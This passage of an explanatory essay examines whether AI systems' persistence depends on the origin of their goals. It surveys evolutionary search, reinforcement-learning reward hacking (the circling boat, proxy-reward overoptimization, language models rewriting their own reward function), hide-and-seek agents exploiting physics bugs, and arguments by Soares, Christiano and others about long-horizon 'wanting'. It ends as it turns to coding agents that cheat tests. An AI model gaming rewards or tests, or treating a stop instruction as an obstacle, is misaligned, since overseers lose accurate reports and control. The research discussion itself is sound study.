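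The researchers then marked the code that did the discarding as off limits. In the only long run that finished, a program that actually discarded most of the memory led with a score of 90.7 after 1,073 rounds. By round 1,264, another program had overtaken it with 95.6 because the same piece of code was missing again, this time from the off-limits part. However, the software didn't enforce the limits and the model's instructions never mentioned them, so there was no real barrier to get round.

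A search can keep making progress only if it generates useful changes, and in the same project it sometimes failed to. From one unpromising starting program, 500 rounds of search never produced a candidate that reached the 45 points needed for full evaluation, and the best scored 6.2.

With a language model writing the changes, the evolutionary loop itself may contribute rather little. Oved and colleagues compared evolution with simply asking the model for thousands of fresh programs. After they removed exploits from the scheduling results and gave both methods the same amount of computing, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. Only one task, a geometry problem on which repeated editing kept paying off, gave it a lead of more than 20%. (Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so its advantage might have grown.)

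Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* when they searched for known loopholes in simulated versions of real regulations. An evolutionary method found 53.4% of them, and repeated sampling found 53.8%. Language models are trained on text describing many tricks, so these searches are less clear examples of persistence without understanding than Krcah's or Ofria's.

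### The population and the organism

The population in Ofria's computer got round the test by losing most of its mutants. No individual organism met a setback and then tried something else, at least not in the way a person would. An organism that failed the test was removed, and one that passed had never faced the problem before and had no information about the organisms that had failed.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski separates two processes that people often lump together as optimization. Selection tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. Control follows a single path and steers along it. A heat-seeking missile is a controller, because it flies only once and has to correct its course on the way. Natural selection and the evolutionary algorithms in this section are both forms of selection.

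Selection can get past an obstacle even when almost every candidate fails. A method that loses 999 robots in a river and keeps the one that crosses is no use to a controller that has to get one particular robot across. So we can infer little about a single machine from the persistence of a population, unless the machine can somehow use selection itself.

One of two common ways to do that is to put the selection inside the machine. Demski notes that a chess program has to play each game move by move, like any controller, but it chooses each move by first examining a great many candidates. The failures happen in simulation, where they use only computing time.

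The other way is to do the selection beforehand. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose designers used a simulator to evolve many ways of walking. When a leg broke, the robot tried some of them and, in under two minutes, found one that worked. It coped with the injury without needing to stay alive, even though an injury to itself was the obstacle where a self-maintaining system seemed most likely to have an advantage. However, it didn't repair the leg, which a living thing might manage to do. Reinforcement learning also searches beforehand, because training is a search over policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions.

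Demski is unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of looking at the same system. Viewed from outside, Ofria's whole population could be described as a single controller that raised copying speeds despite two barriers. Either description is compatible with the power thesis, provided experimenters say in advance which system they are testing.

Treating the population as an agent has its limits, though. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers let populations evolve their own mutation rates, expecting better results, but the rates fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that stops mutating does better over the next few generations, and selection favours it even though it can no longer improve. An agent with foresight that wanted a high score in the long run would have kept mutation going.

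### Whose persistence is it?

One objection is that all the persistence belongs to the people who build the loop, pay for the computer and restart the loop when a run goes wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) illustrates this with eleven mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system driven by a language model, for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. They would often launch a short run, see what happened and restart a modified version. Loopholes were a frequent problem, even though an AI assistant checked the set-ups for known ones. One run created a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. A user complained that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

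The objection is right about what links one run to the next. Krcah's toppling poles came from a new set of experiments, and only Krcah persisted from the first set to the second, so we don't need to assume that the search carried over any information about the loss of its towers.

The objection is much weaker within a run. Ofria's first test was already in place when copying speeds began to rise, and he did nothing to raise them. He kept the computer on because he wanted speeds to stay flat, which explains why evolution continued but not why speeds rose. Someone who thinks artefacts only serve their makers' purposes would have to identify a purpose of Ofria's that the rise served.

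People did control when the search stopped. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to rule this out, but the search got round the correction with results that broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration, which the search had no way to prevent.

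## Reinforcement learning: does more capability mean more loophole exploitation?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. A designer writes a rule for awarding points, and training makes the agent better at earning them. Because the rule comes from the designer, any goal the agent acquires is derived. Researchers can make the agent more capable without changing the rule, which is the easier half of the experiment that would separate the power thesis from the origin thesis. They have mostly done this to study loophole exploitation, which is related to tenacity but distinct from it.

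### Policy, reward and update

An agent's policy is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives each available action a probability. The reward is the number of points that follow an action. After some attempts, the training program makes an update, a small change to the network that makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

Suppose a boat in a video game can either circle or sail on, and its policy gives each action a probability of 50%. The boat circles and earns 1 point. One update rule adds 2 × reward × (1 − p) to the log-odds of the action taken, where p is that action's current probability and the log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The probability of circling rises to 73%, then to 82% if the boat circles again and earns another point. The rule works even if the policy contains no information about points or who awards them.

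Training is a search over policies, and the policy it produces is a controller in Demski's sense. Either could be persistent. Training is persistent if it finds new ways to earn reward after someone blocks the old ones, and a trained policy is persistent if it can get around an obstacle during a single attempt, with no further updates.

### The boat that never finished the race

The standard example of loophole exploitation comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average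 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards for intermediate steps can change which policy is best, and in this game the best policy was to go in circles.

The training process looks relentless, because it settled on the lagoon despite fires and collisions. But if someone moved the three targets after training, the boat might keep circling an empty patch of water. OpenAI doesn't describe testing this.

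*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) ran similar tests on 15 Atari games. Agents that had learned the standard games played altered versions, including some designed to be easier, and their scores fell sharply in most of them. The researchers also trained 134 people on the original games, and these players adapted easily to the changes.

Agents can learn the altered games if training continues on them. In *HackAtari* (2024), agents trained on the original games did worse in slightly unfamiliar situations, while agents trained on the variations learned to handle the changes. For agents like these, most of the persistence is in the training process, and the finished policy might not seem tenacious on its own.

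### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on reward does not necessarily end up wanting reward. He uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part in those successes. Selecting for high reward doesn't single out robots that want reward either, because a robot that cares only about tidying earns just as much during training. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes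 without making that their main aim. He adds that a clever robot would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

An experiment with a platform game produced the kind of mismatch he has in mind. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin lay at the end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and competently reached the end of the level.

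Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without planning over a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports a reply from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Gwern's case is strongest for agents that plan. For example, a chess program that searches for winning moves is pursuing the win when it chooses a move.

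Language models raise a different difficulty. They are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be present for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner accepts this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He says it would count against his view if an agent, after ordinary training, tampered with its reward and picked reward over the task more than 70% of the time.

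The closest experiment so far, by Denison and colleagues (2024), fell well short of that. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit, and some models then rewrote their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened in under 1% of cases. Turner puts the count at 8 in 33,000 trials and takes it as support. But according to the review, neither retraining nor training for harmlessness removed the behaviour.

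The boundary between training and policy can also disappear. *Two notions of a goal* points out that the two kinds of optimization are separate only in an agent whose training ends. An agent that keeps learning while it acts, as people do, carries out both kinds, so the persistence of its training is also persistence of the agent itself.

Turner's argument makes the dispute about origin harder to test. Two agents trained on the same reward may not end up with the same goal, since a large network may come to aim at something a small one never learned to represent. In the experiments below, researchers held the assigned goal fixed, but they can't be sure the acquired goal stayed fixed too.

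### Making agents more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a proxy reward, a flawed stand-in for what the designer wants, and scored them on the true reward. They define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They varied it by changing network size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. All four are inputs, so the definition isn't circular.

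The agents worked in four simulated environments. Some drove a few of the cars on a busy road, some set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, some flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and some gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards and varied the networks' size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Proxy rewards tested | Larger networks earned less true reward | The drop was sudden |
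|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** | **4** |

In these five cases, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward while their true reward fell. The sudden drops happened when networks above a certain size switched strategies. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the main road, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the main road never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car was stuck.

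A designer might not have predicted this, because in most of the tasks the proxy and true rewards rose and fell together across an agent's attempts, even in some where optimizing the proxy did harm.

Pan and colleagues tested the other three inputs in one environment each. Longer training in Riverraid raised both rewards at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Making agents more capable through more precise control of the cars or more testing for the virus also lowered the true reward, but changed the proxy reward little.

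Some of the failures are also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks kept patients safer by giving them more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because their true reward is based on the cost to a patient, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, giving more insulin stops saving money once it takes more than about 4,200 extra units to prevent one visit, but few doctors would call preventing that visit a loophole. In one Riverraid task, which rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks mostly flew better and scored more of the game's points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start.

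The results show that capability can increase exploitation when the assigned goal and its origin stay the same. But the researchers wrote the nine proxies to study flawed rewards, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong.

### Measuring how far optimization goes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rise and fall of true reward in finer detail, using language models trained with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the people, and its scores counted as the true reward. Smaller proxy reward models learned from pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled.

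The researchers optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting policy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. To calculate KL, one takes each answer the optimized policy gives, finds how many times likelier it is than under the starting policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The distance d is the square root of KL. True reward, R, then followed these two curves:

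best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counts against it. Each method has its own values. In both formulas, true reward rises, peaks and falls, but it falls more slowly with reinforcement learning because log d grows more slowly than d. (Gao and colleagues doubt that the second formula holds close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

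For best-of-n, the researchers calculated KL as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With n = 1,000, KL is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.91, and d is its square root, about 2.43. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, true reward is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
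| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, the best number of answers to sample is about 150. Sampling more finds answers that the proxy scores higher and the gold model scores lower. By Yudkowsky's formula, picking the top answer out of 1,000 is roughly 10 bits of optimization power, but the bits added by going from 150 answers to 1,000 give the designer worse answers.

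Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The usual formula for KL divergence is less reliable. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off as n grows, while the formula's value keeps rising.

A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. True reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. They infer that a larger policy starts out with better answers but doesn't apply more optimization power to the reward model. Larger reward models did help, because they made β smaller. So a bigger system doesn't necessarily exploit its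 reward more, unless its size also makes it search harder for a higher score.

Later research has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true reward such optimization can gain:

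gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the other term, more optimization can increase true reward, and the limit rises with √K, as in Gao and colleagues' early results. Once K exceeds the other term, the data determine the limit, and further optimization can't raise it.

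Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew slowly, roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is still uncertain. The true reward also came from a model rather than from people.

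### Why stronger models sometimes exploit less

Recent evaluations of language models that write software seem to give conflicting results on whether more capable models exploit loopholes more. *SpecBench* (2026) gives models a set of visible tests and then checks their programs against hidden ones. Nearly all models do well on the visible tests, but weaker models do much worse than stronger ones on the hidden tests. The gap between the two scores shrinks as general ability rises, though it never reaches zero.

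By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found much more loophole exploitation after reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of that training, it compared two sibling models on identical tasks, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with R1-Zero representing reinforcement learning.

These results may be compatible, because general skill and optimization against a particular measure are different kinds of power. A skilled programmer doesn't need a loophole to pass the visible tests, since a working program will pass them. A weak one may manage only code that fits those tests, so some of *SpecBench*'s gap may be incompetence rather than exploitation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not it is honest. The boat could score more by circling in the lagoon than by running the best possible race, whereas a skilled programmer has no such incentive to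 use a loophole. The power thesis predicts that capable systems will score well on the measure, but they will use a loophole to do so only if it scores higher than the honest route or is easier to find.

### When someone blocks the route

An agent that exploits a loophole may have taken the easiest route to a high score, so exploitation alone is weak evidence of tenacity. Nobody was trying to stop the boat from circling, for example. Better evidence comes from experiments in which an opponent or a researcher blocks a strategy that had been working.

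*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite reward. Both teams also lost points for straying too far outside the play area. Neither team was directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps, but each team's successful strategies created new problems for the other to solve.

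| Games played, approximately | New strategy | Obstacle it dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run | None |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | The seekers' pursuit |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | The shelter walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | The seekers' ramps |
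| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | The locked ramps |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building | The seekers' riding |

The researchers had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps. After about 270 million more games, the seekers got past that obstacle by riding boxes, which exploited a loophole in the simulated physics. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and an agent that grips the box beneath it moves the box too.

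Scale mattered here as well. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update. The standard batch was 64,000 pieces of experience, and runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Even with the same reward, a smaller batch could be enough to prevent the later strategies from appearing. Less variety in the layouts also led to fewer strategies.

Again, most of the persistence was in the training process rather than in the agents. The early seekers learned to ride boxes past locked ramps because updates over hundreds of millions of games strengthened the moves that happened to work, not because they thought of the idea. The finished policies coped with new arrangements of walls and boxes in every game, so they were probably less brittle than the Atari agents. Yet when Baker and colleagues trained them further on new tasks, they had only a modest advantage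 over agents without the earlier training.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems, using tests with several known weaknesses as the reward. In their main example, the pass rate on these tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. When the researchers fixed some of the weaknesses, training shifted the model towards exploiting those that remained, much as Ofria's organisms found new ways past his test.

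Beigi and colleagues also replaced the flawed reward with an accurate one partway through training. Visible exploitation subsided, but the model could still identify what the flawed tests would accept when they questioned it directly. Exploitation returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward. The persistence therefore came partly from what the trained policy had retained, although the behaviour resumed only with renewed training.

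When the origin of the goal was held fixed, more optimization often led to more exploitation, and agents sometimes found a way past a deliberate block. That counts against the claim that persistent behaviour requires a self-grounded goal, at least when the system under test is the whole training process. The experiments don't test the weaker claim that a goal's origin adds to persistence, because engineers supplied every reward and no study compared its agents with equally capable ones that had to earn reward to stay in existence. In hide-and-seek, for example, a seeker that never found anyone only lost a point at every step after the preparation time before the next game began.

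## Why hard, long tasks reward persistence

The hide-and-seek agents could lose millions of games in training while they learned to get past each obstacle. A project to cure a disease may get only one run, so whatever carries it out has to handle setbacks during that run. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system able to do this will be persistent. His argument doesn't depend on where the system's goal came from.

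### Soares's argument

Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in reply to people who thought language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had expected driven machines would change their minds. He answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

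1. A long task in a large and surprising world keeps running into events that break the plan.
2. Nobody can write a plan for every contingency in advance, because there are far too many.
3. So a system that succeeds has to notice when its plan has failed and work out a new one.
4. The new plan has to aim at the same target. A system that wandered off towards something else after each setback would rarely reach the target it started with.
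5. A system that keeps turning back towards one target, whatever gets in the way, wants that target "in the behaviourist sense".

Soares makes no claim about feelings or what happens inside the machine. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

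He defended the second step in an earlier comment about scientific research. Suppose a project has 20 experiments, each with four possible results. A plan covering every sequence of results needs 4²⁰ branches, or about 1.1 trillion. A researcher who waits for each result before choosing the next experiment has to deal with only 20 results. Some results also force scientists to rethink basic concepts, and a complete plan would have to include that rethinking even for results that never occur.

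The forum writer dxu gives a reason for the fourth step in *dxu's shortform*. As a task gets longer, the possible paths through it multiply, and it becomes hard to set useful rules for the path itself. Briefly describing the outcome is much easier, and a reasoning system can use that description to choose each action.

Length alone doesn't make a task demanding in this way. One of Soares's examples was a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, but the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then plant the hints. Very little interferes with that plan. Soares also allows that enormous amounts of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer. Evolutionary algorithms got past obstacles in much the same way, without planning.

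### How length changes the odds

A small calculation shows why setbacks matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose each step of a task has a 2% chance of a setback. A system with a fixed plan fails at the first one, while a system that replans recovers from 90% of them. A third system also recovers from 90%, but switches to a different goal after half of its recoveries.

| Steps in the task | Fixed plan | Replans and keeps its target | Replans but often changes target |
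|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| 40 | 45% | 92% | 64% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 33% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% | 11% |

On ten-step tasks, the system that replans and keeps its target succeeds only 1.2 times as often as the one with a fixed plan, but on 200-step tasks it succeeds about 38 times as often. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would therefore favour replanning much more strongly than training on short ones would. The calculation assumes that the system can recover from most setbacks, which requires the search ability and world model central to the power thesis.

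### Training for doggedness

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. On the supplement page *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask which medical problems an AI could solve without being persistent. They think Alzheimer's disease might need only some simple drug discoveries, and they aren't sure about cancer. They argue that curing ageing would take a dogged and strategic system, because it requires an extremely deep understanding of biochemistry. They expect AI systems to become more driven as companies train them on harder problems, even if nobody intends this. As an example, they say OpenAI's o1 showed driven behaviour in a computer-security exercise, although it was trained to solve general puzzles rather than to hack.

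Persistence can help even when it has the wrong target. Early humans who kept trying to get a hot meal or a sharper axe had more descendants than those who didn't, even though descendants were not their goal. These drives served reproduction well for a long time, until people became clever enough to invent birth control and their behaviour diverged from what evolution had selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar in machines, so training could produce a persistent system that pursues neither what its designers rewarded nor what its users asked for.

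*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* argues that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to predict, but two that are extremely good at steering it may pursue quite different outcomes. An observer therefore can't tell from ability alone which outcome a system will pursue.

The human example doesn't help much in deciding between the power thesis and the origin thesis, because early humans had both needs and the ability to plan. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which the supplement also mentions, had no needs, but it faced only the obstacles an opponent can create on a chessboard.

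### A loop that replans

The simplest machinery that would satisfy Soares's argument is a loop. In *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a beaver mending a dam, though they admit that they are guessing about what goes on in a beaver's brain. Its behaviour might break down like this:

1. *Model.* The beaver has some idea of where the water is getting through and how twigs would hold it back.
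2. *Plan.* It considers what it could do about the leak and settles on adding twigs at a particular spot.
3. *Act.* It grabs some twigs and puts them there.
4. *Detect failure.* The twigs are rotten and break, and the dam still leaks.
5. *Replan.* It learns that twigs of that colour and texture tend to break, and it fetches some that look different.

The target, a dam that doesn't leak, stays the same throughout. Each part of the loop contributes something different to tenacity.

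The model lets a system find routes it has never used. If a road is closed, a driver who has learned the street map can work out another way, but one who has only memorised directions for a single route, such as "sharp left at the gas station", cannot.

Planning lets a system cope when old answers stop working. Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the best, while the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. Given the new rules, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. Many trained policies resemble the table to some degree, which may be why the Atari agents did so badly when researchers altered their games.

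A system that can't detect failure may persist without making progress. If a thermostat turns the heating on below 70°F and its thermometer sticks at 67°F (about 19°C), the heating will keep running however hot the room becomes, because the thermostat can't detect that the room has passed the target temperature.

Even a system that detects a problem may respond with the same plan every time. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and check inside before bringing it in. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight inside.

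The wasps in both colonies presumably had the same need to feed their young, so the origin of the goal doesn't explain why only one wasp overcame Fabre's interference. The ability to change a failing plan does explain it, although nobody knows what was happening in either wasp's brain. The need to feed its young might still explain why the first wasp kept trying.

These examples compare different animals and devices, which is weaker evidence than removing one part of the loop from a single machine and retesting it. They do show that the parts can work whether the target came from a need, a designer or a user. If the target's origin affects a system with such a loop, it most likely affects whether the system replans or stops after each failure. In his argument, Soares says little about that decision beyond noting that a system that gives up too soon won't finish a long task.

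### A new prompt, a new goal

Christiano also objected to Soares's definition of wanting. Suppose a system is very good at answering "What would achieve X?" and adapts its answers to obstacles. If someone connects it to equipment that carries out its advice, it will often achieve X despite setbacks, so by Soares's definition it wants X. Christiano suggests asking it what would achieve Y instead. If it now works just as well towards Y, whoever writes the prompt controls what it pursues. Arguments about AI risk usually assume that people can't control what a machine wants, so he accuses defenders of the argument of switching between two meanings of "want".

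Soares could say that a single answer isn't enough to complete a long task. But another commenter noted that a user can ask again after every setback. The same commenter imagined an AI working on six-month projects while a person rated each hour of its work by how helpful it looked. Training on those ratings might produce a system that aimed only to satisfy the rater. That system might still finish the projects, though perhaps less efficiently.

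Defenders of Soares reply that a goal that a prompt can change is still a goal. They read him as claiming that a system able to finish long tasks will pursue some goal, and they consider whether people can see and control that goal a separate question.

If that reply is right, the claim about tenacity holds, but the conclusion about risk doesn't follow, because a tenacious system may still accept a new goal, as the navigation app does. Christiano's imagined system fits the power thesis fairly well. Its goals come from prompts and last only as long as the prompts, yet it gets around obstacles with the same skill whether its goal is X or Y.

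Steven Byrnes, who reviewed *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in 2024, also thought it fell short of showing that disaster was likely. A machine might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and it could put integrity first when the two conflict. Engineers might build its drive to finish so that turning on its users never looks attractive to it. People could also avoid building machines that pursue long projects on their own, for instance by keeping a human involved. But Byrnes accepts Soares's central point. Language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals, which relieves people worried about AI. Investors who want an AI that can run a company see this as a problem to fix, and if they succeed, the reason for relief disappears.

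### The model and its loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, engineers add a program that describes the current situation to the model, carries out the action it suggests and then asks for another. The combined system may keep returning to its target even if nothing in the model alone looks like a want. Critics of Soares conclude that the part doing the thinking needn't want anything.

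A test of tenacity has to count everything that deals with the obstacles as part of the agent. Anyone trying to block the agent faces the model and its surrounding program together, just as Ofria faced a whole population of digital organisms. Considering the model separately matters more to someone who wants to stop the agent, because if the persistence lies in the surrounding program, switching off that program is enough.

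However, the model may contribute some persistence of its own. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that early language models such as GPT-2 learned only to predict text, while later models also go through reinforcement learning. A model trained this way might be able to predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word, but if training has discouraged swearing, it will often steer the joke to a different punchline. They also think, more speculatively, that even pure prediction would eventually lead a system to steer, because it would have to direct its own attention to the relevant parts of a problem.

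One commenter compared an agent of this kind to a corporation, which can achieve a long-term goal even if the people doing the work don't care about it. Another replied that employees usually do want to satisfy their bosses. If that comparison holds, the parts of a persistent system need some short-term aims, but none of them has to share the system's long-term goal.

### Fortnow's objection

In *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) rejects all talk of machine desires. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols by following simple instructions. Such instructions can produce behaviour that nobody can predict. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output will have a given property, unless all programs or none have it. Fortnow warns against mistaking this complexity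 for agency. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he attributes that to its training rather than to independent agency, and he worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept much of this. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. Fortnow's point about training is about where the goal came from. It would count against the power thesis only if a goal that came from training led to less persistent behaviour, and he gives no evidence that it does.

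Some of Fortnow's readers replied that human brains may also carry out computations, and that simple steps at one level can amount to agency at a higher one. Another brought up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People do this with chess programs because working through the code would take far too long.

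Still, describing a system as pursuing a goal may be convenient without predicting much. Shah notes that people may do so simply because they have no better account of how the system works. They then have little reason to expect the description to hold in unfamiliar situations, such as an attempt to switch the system off. The noughts-and-crosses programs suggest checking whether the goal still predicts the behaviour when circumstances change. If it does, the description is useful even though the machine is only following instructions.

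### The overturned chessboard

A chess program passes that test only while the game continues. One of Soares's critics pointed out that the program won't react if its opponent overturns the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to move the program's pieces for it. The critic argued that if the program still counts as wanting to win, knowing that a machine wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world. If it doesn't count, a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

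Soares had already described the difference between chess and larger tasks as one of degree. With a camera and a suitable model, a chess program could detect that the pieces were on the floor, and with a robot arm too, it could pick them up. Searching more deeply for chess moves would not help it do either, but these additions would make it more tenacious without changing where its goal came from.

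The critic is still right about a good deal. A system can deliberately work around an obstacle only if its model represents the problem and one of its available actions would help. A navigation app can't avoid a flooded road that nobody has reported, and it can't drain the water even after someone reports the flood. So a system can be very skilled at one kind of task and completely passive outside it.

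Long, open-ended tasks tend to expand what a system knows and what it can do. A program that ranks molecules may rank them very well and still do nothing when a funder cancels the project, because it has no information about funders and no way to contact them. An agent that runs the whole project has to deal with late deliveries, failed experiments and budget cuts, so it will probably know about the funder and have a way to contact them. Whether it tries to get the cancellation reversed depends on whether it treats the funder's decision as another obstacle or as an instruction to stop.

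## Language-model agents: persistence on goals given in a prompt

When a user asks a language-model agent to fix a bug or pay an invoice, the agent's goal is derived, because it comes from the user. The agent's existence doesn't depend on the outcome. Researchers can deliberately block the task and record what the agent does next, which makes these agents the clearest current test of whether a system without needs will pursue a goal past an obstacle.

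The power thesis includes two claims about language-model agents. The sufficiency claim is that an assigned goal can be enough to make an agent tenacious, and a few well-documented cases would establish it. The capability claim is that more capable agents are more tenacious, and testing it requires comparing agents that differ in ability and little else.

### How an agent works through a task

Developers call the program around a language model a harness. It gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running commands, and adds the result of each tool call to a history that the model receives before its next reply. Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) that the harness stops when a reply doesn't request a tool. The task may not be complete at that point, so a developer who wants more persistence can instruct the model to keep going or have the harness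 prompt it to continue.

An obstacle can be anything that makes the expected route fail, such as a missing file or a refused command. Many of the studies below close every honest route, so the agent has to either stop or cheat. Even a very capable agent may stop because it was instructed to, so stopping isn't a sign of weakness. Cheating is evidence of tenacity only towards the outcome it achieves, which may not be the one the user wanted.

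### Tests that no honest program can pass

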